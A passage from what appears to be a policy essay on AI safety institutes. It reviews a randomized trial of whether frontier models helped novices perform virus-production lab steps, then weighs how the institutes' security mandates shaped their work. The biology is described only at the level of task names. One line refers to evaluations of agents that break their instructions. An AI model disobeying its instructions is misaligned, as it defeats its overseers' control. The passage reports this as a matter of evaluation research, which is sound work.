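The evidence on biology is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous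 requests.

The participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a type of virus not known to cause disease. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
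| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | No significant difference |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance |
| Estimated effect on a typical task, calculated afterwards | 1.4 times the success rate | Baseline | Plausible range 0.74 to 2.62 times |

The group with AI also got further through the work, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Yet their belief that the models were helping fell over the eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video of someone handling cells teaches more than a written explanation.

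Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result "gives us some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right for the participants and models tested. UK AISI found that models help novices write feasible protocols, which is compatible with this conclusion because a novice can have a good plan and still fail to carry it out.

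The trial does not settle how much priority biology should have, partly because it was too small for such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. On the main measure, the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half.

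The participants were also novices with four hours of training in using the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A trained biologist with bad intentions might gain more, or might gain nothing because he already knows the methods. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Newer models and tools built for biology may help more than the models of mid-2025. But the study may overstate the risk in one respect, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

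Even a precise result would answer only part of the question. Suppose that *N* people a year try to make a biological weapon, that each has a probability *p* of succeeding without AI, that AI multiplies this probability by *r*, and that each success causes harm *H*. The extra harm from AI is then

*N* × *p* × (*r* − 1) × *H*.

The trial gives a rough estimate of *r* for harmless tasks. It does not measure *N*, which might rise if AI makes people think they could succeed, and it can't measure *H*. If *H* is a pandemic, a small increase in *r* could justify a large research programme. But there is no extra harm, however terrible the weapon, if *r* is really 1 and *N* doesn't change, so the measurement is worth repeating.

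The trial also exposes a weakness in Lutnick's idea of demonstrable risk. Two months before it ended, he named biosecurity as an example of such a risk, but an official who applied his standard strictly might conclude from the trial that nobody had yet demonstrated the danger. Lutnick's list makes sense only if a risk can be severe enough to include without complete proof, and someone who accepts that for biology needs another reason to leave out loss of control.

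### What the mandate caused

Much of what the institutes did after 2025 would probably have happened under their old names. UK AISI's first published tests had already concentrated on security threats and autonomous systems. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), written before either renaming, describes the British and American bodies as committed to safety from a technical and empirical perspective. As models became better at hacking, testers would have needed harder cyber tasks whatever ministers called the institute. The work on agents that break their instructions was also, at least in part, a response to how models behaved.

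Britain and the United States faced the same improving models, so comparing them helps to isolate the effect of their mandates. Britain created a criminal misuse team and the United States did not, while CAISI devoted its main public evaluations to Chinese models. Those differences reflect what Kyle, Lutnick and the White House asked for, and better models can't explain them. The comparison is rough, since the two bodies also differed in money, staff and political circumstances.

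In Britain, the security mandate most clearly affected work on bias, because Kyle excluded bias by name and no advance in AI had made it less important. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the institute's early work on bias might have led to only a few more studies under the old remit. In the United States, the deletions from the research partners' agreement came after Trump's order of January 2025 but before Lutnick announced the institute's new name, so the new name can't have caused them.

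The tighter American control over models in 2026 is the hardest case to attribute to the security mandate. A model that can break into company networks would worry officials under any mandate, and Biden had already assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA. But Leicht argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that AI's move into national security was not inevitable. Officials could have responded to the same test results by sharing models with allies sooner, so that more countries could repair their systems. Improved models explain why Washington became more cautious, but not why it withheld models from the British testers it had worked with since 2024.
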